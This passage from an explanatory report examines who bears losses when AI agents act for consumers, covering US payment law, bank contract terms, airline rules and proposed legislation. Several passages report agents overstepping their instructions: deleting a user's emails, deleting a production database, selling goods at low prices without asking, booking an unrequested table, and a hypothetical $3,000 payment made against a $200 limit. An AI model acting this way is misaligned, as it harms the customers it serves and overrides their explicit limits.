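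The security concerns are still real. In September, before these restrictions were announced, a group of banks warned that shopping agents could expose card details and weaken payment security (Revell, 2026, *Banks warn AI shopping agents could increase risk of scams*). Albu says regulators have privately welcomed the restrictions. An agent that moves idle money also has to estimate how much the customer can spare, and Hello Digit got that estimate wrong.

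Both motives probably play a part, and the restrictions so far are consistent with either. A better test would be whether banks let an agent prepare a transfer to a rival bank for the customer to approve in the bank's own app. This would address most of the worry about payments the customer did not direct, while still letting the money leave. A bank that refused even this without a good security reason would appear to be protecting its deposits.

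Advice alone may not help customers much in the meantime. If savers respond like the mobile customers who mostly turned down cheaper plans, an agent that can only tell them about a better rate will move far less money than one that can act for them.

### Harms to customers and to firms

Overdraft fees are the clearest financial harm to customers in these cases, and the people charged had little money to spare. Customers also lost choices. Robb says Muse accepted low offers without asking him, so he lost the chance to hold out for a better price, although no sale took place. A saver whose bank blocks an agent may also lose the choice of a better account that the agent might have found.

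Lost privacy is harder to restore than lost money. Robb can get another keyboard sale, but a stranger will still know where he lives. Customers who give an agent a bank password take a similar risk with everything in the account, even if they only want help with one bill.

The time people spend repairing such errors is rarely recorded. Lemkin, for example, had to spend time recovering his data. Usman drove his family across the city for a meeting that nobody on the other side knew about. He wasn't a customer of Muse, the service that failed him, so measuring its performance only by its users' satisfaction would leave him out.

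The direct costs to firms have so far been small compared with penalties and lost trust. Hello Digit's penalty was far larger than the redress, and Who Gives A Crap took its whole agent offline after one wrong answer. Lemkin first said he would never trust Replit again but later praised its changes, which suggests that a quick, specific fix can win back some trust. Liability is less certain. A Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay for its chatbot's wrong advice, and banks worry that they will have to refund payments made by agents they didn't build.

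An agent's mistake doesn't necessarily harm both the firm and the customer. When the agent pays a refund it shouldn't, as in Project Vend, the firm loses money and the customer gains it. If the agent wrongly refuses a refund, the firm may record a saving. A firm that looks for mistakes only in its own losses will therefore find those that favor customers before those that harm them.

### Rates, successes and unnoticed harm

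None of the AI agent cases shows how often such mistakes happen. The number of published incidents depends on how many actions agents take, how often those actions go wrong, how often somebody notices, and how often the story reaches the press.

A single news story is compatible with very different error rates. Muse had 3 million downloads when the Guardian reported on Robb. Suppose its users had made 10 requests each, or 30 million in total, and noticed half of the mistakes. If one request in 1,000 went badly wrong and one in 15,000 of the noticed mistakes reached the press, there would be one story. There would also be one story if the error rate were 100 times lower, at one in 100,000, and one in 150 of the noticed mistakes reached the press.

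The people in these stories could also reach an audience unusually easily. Lemkin runs a community for entrepreneurs, Yue works on AI safety at Meta, Robb reviews technology, and Smith is an investor who posts online. A pensioner whose agent booked the wrong train would be less likely to make the news. Hello Digit's customers weren't famous, but a regulator could obtain the company's records, so that case includes a count of refund requests and an estimate of how many users the app harmed.

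Successes are even less likely to be reported. Yue's agent worked for weeks before it deleted anything, and nobody would have written about an agent that sorted her email correctly. Smith said the egg order was the first time an AI's mistake had affected him in the real world, so he may have had many uneventful orders before that.

Incident databases don't solve this problem, because they rely largely on the same news reports and can be slow to add cases. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) covers Yue's case, but its editors created the entry on 18 June, almost four months after the event. The database files The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) under incident 1152 and the CFPB's 2022 announcement about Hello Digit under incident 1222, so it seems to have added the older case later. A rise in entries may therefore reflect editors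 adding older cases.

Descriptions of the same incident can also differ. The OECD's entry *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), which has an AI-generated summary, describes an agent that ignored a safety rule. Yue says the rule had dropped out of the text the model was working from. Someone who counted causes from the summaries might look for a more obedient model, when the better fix is to store permissions outside that text.

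Harm that nobody notices goes unreported. Robb found out what Muse had done because a buyer turned up and nobody met him. If he had been at home and sold the keyboard for $20 less than he could have got, he might never have known that Muse had bargained badly.

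## Laws and contracts that decide who bears the loss

A customer who loses money through an automated action might try to recover it from the firm whose agent acted, the company that made the customer's own agent, or the bank that paid. Different rules govern each dispute, so a customer can lose one and win another over the same mistake. Most of these rules depend much more on what the customer authorised than on who initiated the action.

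### When a firm's own agent is wrong

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024. Jake Moffatt needed to travel after a grandmother's death and asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the reduction within 90 days. But the airline didn't give the reduction after travel, as a page linked in the chatbot's answer explained.

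Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and rejected it. It found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

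The case was about a statement, so Moffatt had to show that the statement was false and that relying on it had cost money. If an agent changes a passenger's booking, the passenger can argue that the airline broke its contract without having to show reliance, and the change will be in the airline's own records. This should make actions easier to prove than statements, but the passenger has no claim if the contract allows the change, even if they didn't want it. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind courts.

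California has since ruled out a similar defence by statute. Vogel (2026), in *Your AI assistant is acting in your name. Who signed off?*, reports that companies there can no longer escape civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. A customer still has to show that the company did something wrong.

### Contracts that nobody read

Software can also commit people to contracts. Every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Under section 14, two parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a paper by a trade group for retail banks, points out that this rule long predates AI agents that make payments but may help firms enforce what those agents agree to.

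Section 10 lets customers who make a mistake while dealing with a firm's software cancel the result if the software gave them no chance to prevent or correct it. They must tell the firm promptly once they notice the mistake, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have benefited from it. The firm can't remove this right by contract. The right would protect a customer who typed 11 instead of 1 on a website that charged them without showing a confirmation page.

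But the right covers mistakes "made by the individual". If the customer's agent orders 11, the software made the mistake, so it isn't clear that the right applies. The claim is weaker still if there was a confirmation page, even if only the agent saw it. Without this right, the customer would have to rely on the ordinary law of mistake, which mostly helps people when the other side knew or should have known about the mistake. A shop that receives an order for 72 eggs may have no reason to suspect one.

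### If a thief takes $3,000

Payments have their own rules. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and Regulation E, which puts it into effect, protect people in the US when money leaves their bank accounts electronically without their permission. Benton (2025), in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act*, sets out how much of a loss the customer has to bear. Suppose a thief steals a debit card and uses it to take $3,000 in a single transfer:

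| When the transfer happens and when the customer reports the theft | The most the customer bears |
|---|---|
| The customer reports within two business days of learning that the card is gone | $50 |
| The transfer happens after those two days, and the customer reports later but within 60 days of the statement that shows it | $500 |
| The transfer happens more than 60 days after the bank sent a statement showing an earlier theft that the customer never reported | $3,000 |

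The bank can charge the higher amounts only if it shows that an earlier report would have prevented the transfer. If the thief used the account number without a card or code, the customer owes nothing as long as they report the transfer within 60 days of the statement.

These limits stay the same even if the customer was careless, for example by writing their PIN on the card. The bank can't raise them by contract, and customers can't waive their rights under the Act.

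### If an agent moves $3,000

Now suppose the customer gives an AI agent the login to their account so it can pay household bills, and tells it never to pay more than $200 without asking. The agent mistakes a builder's estimate for a bill and sends the builder $3,000. The builder has done no work and goes out of business before the customer notices.

The customer reports the payment the same day, but may have to bear the whole $3,000 rather than the $50 they would owe after a theft. The U.S. Code defines an unauthorised transfer as one that someone other than the customer starts without actual authority, and from which the customer gets no benefit. It excludes transfers by anyone the customer gave a card, code or other means of access, unless the customer has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The official commentary on Regulation E applies the exclusion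 to a relative or co-worker who goes beyond what the customer allowed, and makes the customer fully liable.

The customer can't rely on the $200 limit against the bank, because they gave that limit only to the agent and the bank never knew about it. They can protect themselves by telling the bank to stop accepting the agent's transfers. If the agent sends $3,000 on Monday, the customer tells the bank on Tuesday, and the agent sends another $3,000 on Wednesday, the exclusion covers only Monday's payment.

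The Act also treats a transfer as unauthorised only if the customer receives no benefit from it. If the agent had moved the $3,000 to the customer's own savings account at another bank, the transfer would not count as unauthorised, even if it caused overdraft fees, because the customer would still have the money. In *New Reg E Liability*, Lande (2026), a lawyer writing for banks, expects customers to have trouble meeting this test when an agent buys something they didn't want but did receive.

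### Does software count as a person?

The exclusion refers to a "person", and the CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions* limits that word to natural persons and organisations, such as companies and government agencies. An AI agent is neither, so a customer could argue that the exclusion doesn't apply to it.

This argument has a serious weakness, because the definition of an unauthorised transfer also requires that a "person other than the consumer" started it. If the agent isn't a person, perhaps the customer started the transfer and the agent was only a tool. A customer couldn't blame the bank if their own spreadsheet calculated the wrong payment, and the bank would argue that the agent is no different.

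The customer could reply that the company running the agent started the transfer, and that a company is a person. But the exclusion then applies again, because the customer gave that company the login. So in the ordinary case, where a customer types a bank password into an agent hosted by somebody else, the bank seems to win on either reading.

The customer's position is stronger in at least three other situations:

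- **The customer gave the agent only read-only access.** Regulation E defines an access device as a means of access that the customer can use to start transfers, and a read-only connection isn't one. If the agent found another way to move money, the customer could argue that they never gave it the means to do so.
- **A criminal took control of the agent.** The customer gave the login to the agent's maker and not to the criminal, so the transfer looks much more like a theft.
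- **Someone obtained the login by fraud.** According to the Consumer Bankers Association, the exclusion doesn't apply when a third party got the means of access through fraud or robbery. Lande asks whether a customer could claim to have been tricked into sharing card details by a promise that the agent wouldn't buy 260 chicken nuggets. That seems a stretch if the maker honestly believed the promise.

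Lawyers disagree about how settled the question of who bears the loss is. *Authorizing Agentic Payments*, by the law firm Goodwin, treats disputes between customers and banks as largely settled, with customers responsible for what happens after they hand over their credentials to a person or an AI. The Consumer Bankers Association regards the question as open, although its members would gain if the exclusion applied. Lande warns that banks could end up paying for agents' mistakes. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers expect litigation over the question. Goodwin's view seems the better reading of the Act when an agent makes a mistake on its own, but it is too broad if it also covers agents that criminals have hijacked.

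### The same $3,000 by other routes

The result also depends on how the agent pays. A different federal law limits a credit card customer's share of an unauthorised charge to $50, but a charge counts as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeds its instructions. But customers can also dispute a credit card purchase that they didn't accept or that the seller didn't deliver as agreed. The card issuer then investigates and credits the customer, and in practice the merchant bears the loss.

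Wire transfers are riskier for the customer. If a bank and its customer have agreed on a reasonable security procedure and the bank follows it in good faith, state law generally binds the customer to the payment even if nobody authorised it.

| How the $3,000 leaves | Who probably bears the loss |
|---|---|
| A thief uses a stolen debit card, and the customer reports it promptly | The bank, apart from $50 |
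| The agent uses the customer's bank login against instructions | The customer |
| A criminal hijacks the agent and uses the login | The bank, though some banks' terms put this loss on the customer |
| The agent buys unwanted goods by credit card | Perhaps the merchant, if the customer didn't accept the goods |
| The agent sends a wire transfer | The customer, if the bank followed the agreed procedure |

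These protections mostly don't cover investments. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act excludes transfers whose main purpose is to buy or sell securities through a regulated broker. If an agent told to hold cash buys $3,000 of shares instead, the customer's rights depend much more on the broker's contract and on securities law. The customer would still own the shares, so the loss would be any fall in their price, not the full $3,000.

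New ways of paying may protect customers even less. The Consumer Bankers Association notes that card networks voluntarily give customers more protection than the law requires and fund it through fees to merchants. An agent looking for the lowest price might choose a payment system without those protections, such as one based on cryptocurrency. The customer might save a few dollars on each purchase but learn that the protections are missing only after something goes wrong.

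### What banks put in their terms

Banks began adding terms about AI agents to their contracts in 2026. Truist's *Service agreement updates to Online and Mobile Banking* has the clearest wording. It summarises terms that take effect on 14 January 2027. Customers may connect an AI agent only by a method Truist has approved, and Truist hasn't approved any agent or outside AI platform yet. If a customer gives an agent access anyway, Truist may treat the agent's instructions as the customer's own, "subject to applicable law", until the customer changes their login details or tells the bank that the agent is no longer authorised. Customers accept the terms by continuing to use online banking.

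Citi's new terms seem to go further. *씨티은행, AI 에이전트가 해킹당해도 고객 책임…JP모건·PNC 이어 약관 고쳤다* (송, 2026) reported in November that they treat everything an outside agent does as the customer's own act, even if someone hacks the agent. PNC and Citizens had also changed their terms, following JPMorgan and Bank of America, and Wells Fargo's changes were due to take effect on 24 November. *Citi Cautions Customers Against Using Third-Party AI Agents* (PYMNTS, 2026) adds that Citi's agreement warns customers against using such agents on its website and app at all.

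The Korea Daily's *AI Banking Liability* (2026) describes the banks' changes as making customers fully liable for an AI assistant's wrong transfers. The banks want that result, but where Regulation E caps the customer's loss at $50, a contract can't raise the cap. Truist acknowledges this with the phrase "subject to applicable law." A clause that covers hacked agents is the most open to challenge, because the customer never gave the hacker access.

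A contract's ban on agents doesn't change the calculation either. If writing a PIN on a card doesn't reduce a customer's protection, it is hard to see why using a forbidden agent should, though a bank might argue that a customer who broke the ban deserves to bear the loss. In the $3,000 example, the customer bears the loss because of the exclusion in the Act, and would probably bear it even if the contract didn't mention AI.

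The terms still give banks a contractual right to block agents, and they may decide the outcome where the Act doesn't apply. They may also discourage customers from making claims they would win. A customer who reads that they are responsible even if someone hacks their agent may never ask for the money back. The Act requires banks to give at least 21 days' written notice of a change that increases a customer's liability, unless security requires an immediate change, but customers can easily ignore a notice about login terms.

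### The case for and against the banks

The banks have a reasonable argument. Under Regulation E, a bank has to prove that a disputed transfer was authorised, yet it usually can't see what the customer told the agent. If it had to refund every payment that a customer said was against instructions, some people would claim refunds for purchases they regretted. The bank also didn't choose the agent and can't fix it. Customers will probably still turn to their bank first, and the Consumer Bankers Association expects inquiries to grow as agents make more payments. According to Albu, Bank of America also worries that customers won't be able to trace money an agent has moved.

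The argument against the banks is that customers can't prevent these mistakes either. They can give clear instructions, as the customer in the example did, but they can't test whether the agent will follow them. Congress limited customers' losses in 1978, when electronic payments were new, and the Consumer Bankers Association itself says those limits gave people the confidence to stop using cash and cheques. People who could lose $3,000 to a misread estimate may reasonably decide not to use agents at all, which may suit banks that hold low-interest deposits.

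In December 2026, PYMNTS's *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies* (2026) reported that regulators had started examining the banks' liability policies, and PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reported that California was considering whether major banks were unfairly shifting losses to customers. Federal banking agencies had left AI agents out of their guidance throughout the year. According to Pape's *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026), state attorneys general want Congress to take the opposite approach.

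### Claims against the agent's maker

If the bank doesn't have to pay, the customer can seek compensation from the company that made the agent. In the $3,000 example, that company is the fairest one to hold responsible, because the agent violated a clear instruction and only its maker could have prevented that. Goodwin considers these disputes the real source of legal risk because payment law doesn't settle them. The outcome depends on what the customer told the agent, how the agent interpreted it, and what records exist.

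Most instructions are less clear than a $200 limit. Goodwin gives the example of an agent that books a connecting flight matching everything the passenger asked for, but with only an hour to clear customs and recheck bags. The passenger could argue that a usable ticket was an obvious, if unstated, condition. An agent can also do more than the customer asked. Vogel cites a Forbes report about the investor Jason Yeh, who asked an assistant called Instinct to find restaurants with available tables. It booked a table, and he was left with a $200 cancellation fee.

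Yeh's case shows why a good claim may not be worth pursuing. A lawyer would cost far more than $200, and most online services' contracts require arbitration and prevent customers from suing as a group. Participants at a 2025 Consumer Bankers Association symposium, including consumer advocates, banks and technology companies, doubted that many people would bring small claims or that customers could negotiate better terms. Product liability law is a poor fit because it mainly covers injuries and damaged property, and the customer in the example has only lost money.

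A regulator can act for many customers at once, especially if a company has broken a promise. The CFPB penalised Hello Digit for deceiving customers about overdrafts, and a company could face a similar case if it advertised that its agent "always asks before spending" and the agent then spent without asking. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests that an agent that favours a seller without disclosing it might also count as deceptive. But a company that promises little and makes honest mistakes would be harder to penalise for deception.

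Makers could also choose to cover such losses. If one payment in 100,000 went wrong and the average loss were $3,000, full refunds would cost 3 cents per payment, not counting false claims and administration. Without refunds, the rare customer whose payment goes wrong could lose a month's rent. Refunds would let the maker spread that loss over everyone who uses the agent, and would give it a financial reason to reduce the agent's error rate.

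### Rights to reach a person

Some laws give customers a right to human involvement rather than to compensation. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. A firm can still make such decisions when a contract requires them, when the law allows them, or when the person has explicitly agreed. If it relies on a contract or on consent, it has to let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

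Article 22 therefore usually leads to human review only after a decision. It probably covers the automatic refusal of a loan. It is less clear whether moving a passenger to a flight 90 minutes later is significant enough, though it might be for someone on the way to a funeral. A firm can't avoid the rule by having an employee pass on the computer's answer. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily.

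California's rule is simpler and applies to customer service in general. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that from 1 January 2027, businesses with more than $500 million in revenue will have 15 minutes to connect a customer with a person or schedule a callback. Fines can reach $5,000 per violation.

This could help passengers like Beverly Hallberg, who had to phone American Airlines to undo a change she hadn't asked for. It wouldn't have stopped the airline's software from making the change, and the original seat may be gone by the time someone calls back. It also wouldn't return the $3,000, although it might help the customer stop the agent before the next payment. Neither law requires a person to approve an action in advance, and reaching an employee is of limited use if that employee can't reverse the action.

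### Refunds the airline must start and choices it must leave open

US and EU law have quite different rules on airlines acting before a customer asks. The US rules on automatic refunds, described earlier for cancelled flights, require the airline to pay without waiting for a request. They also apply when a passenger rejects a significant change, such as moving a domestic flight by at least three hours or an international one by at least six. Congress put those thresholds in a statute in 2024, so the Department of Transportation can't remove them on its own.

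An automatic refund isn't proactive service in Tang and colleagues' sense, because the law determines both when the airline must act and what it must do. But it shows that firms can act first without guessing what a customer wants. The airline knows that it cancelled the flight and what the passenger paid, and can usually calculate the refund easily. The passenger decides the harder question of whether to travel at all, though under the rule their silence can count as a request for a refund.

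EU Regulation 261/2004, which has applied since 2005, reserves that question for the passenger more firmly. After a cancellation, the airline has to offer a choice between:

- a refund within seven days,
- another route to the destination at the earliest opportunity, and
- another route at a later date that suits the passenger, if seats are available.

An airline's agent could still hold a seat on the 9.30 flight for the sleeping passenger in the overnight example. It couldn't treat that booking as final, because the passenger could wake up and choose a refund or a flight next week. The airline can't choose a refund for them either. Under the European Commission's guidelines, an airline that refunds a passenger without offering the choice may also have to pay the difference in price if the passenger buys a comparable ticket.

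The US default helps passengers who would never have claimed a refund, while the EU rule is better for those who still need to travel and can't afford the fares on sale that morning. An agent could satisfy both rules by holding a seat, asking the passenger what they want, and paying the refund promptly if they turn the seat down.

### What the proposals would change

The most detailed US proposal is the AI AGENT Act. Senator Mark Warner released a draft in June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July. It is pending before the Senate's commerce committee, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). The draft, *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), would give users of large online platforms a right to appoint an agent to act for them. Platforms would have to give registered agents access on fair terms, but could set security standards and refuse agents that repeatedly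 help with fraud. The draft covers personal finance, but only services with more than 50 million US customers, which would leave out most banks.

The agent in the $3,000 example would break the draft's rules, which forbid agents from acting against a user's directions or reasonable expectations. The maker couldn't remove this duty through its terms of service. It would also have to keep records of the agent's actions and show them to the user on request, which would make it much easier to prove that the customer had set a $200 limit.

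The customer still might not get the money back. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duties, and the draft attributes an agent's violations to its maker only when there is a "pattern or practice" of them, so a single misread estimate wouldn't qualify. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the draft doesn't divide losses between customers, sellers, platforms and makers when an agent acts without authorisation. The draft would also set up a group of agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' mistakes, but only harm to businesses and the government, not to consumers.

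Another part of the draft could do more for the customer by preventing the payment. It would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology identify or develop standards for permissions limited in scope that a user can withdraw in real time. The agent would carry a permission that the bank could read, instead of logging in with the customer's password. If the permission covered only payments of up to $200, the bank could refuse the $3,000 payment. If the bank paid anyway, the customer could argue that the bank had known the agent lacked authority, which would make the exclusion in the Electronic Fund Transfer Act much harder to apply.

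Payment companies may set rules for agent payments before Congress does. The Consumer Bankers Association thinks new legislation is unlikely soon and suggests that private rules could come first, as they did for payment cards. According to Goodwin, Visa already requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, apply controls that match what the user delegated, and keep records. These rules could stop a $3,000 card payment, but they wouldn't affect an agent that logs in to a bank account. Following them also doesn't protect the agent's maker from a customer's claim.

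Other measures would change the example less. Vogel reports that Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage, but misreading an estimate is probably not reckless. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority advises that existing consumer law makes a firm responsible for an AI agent it uses to deal with consumers, much as it would be for an employee. The authority can fine firms up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking that law. This would matter if the agent's maker had misled the customer about what the agent would do, but it wouldn't settle whether the bank has to refund the payment.
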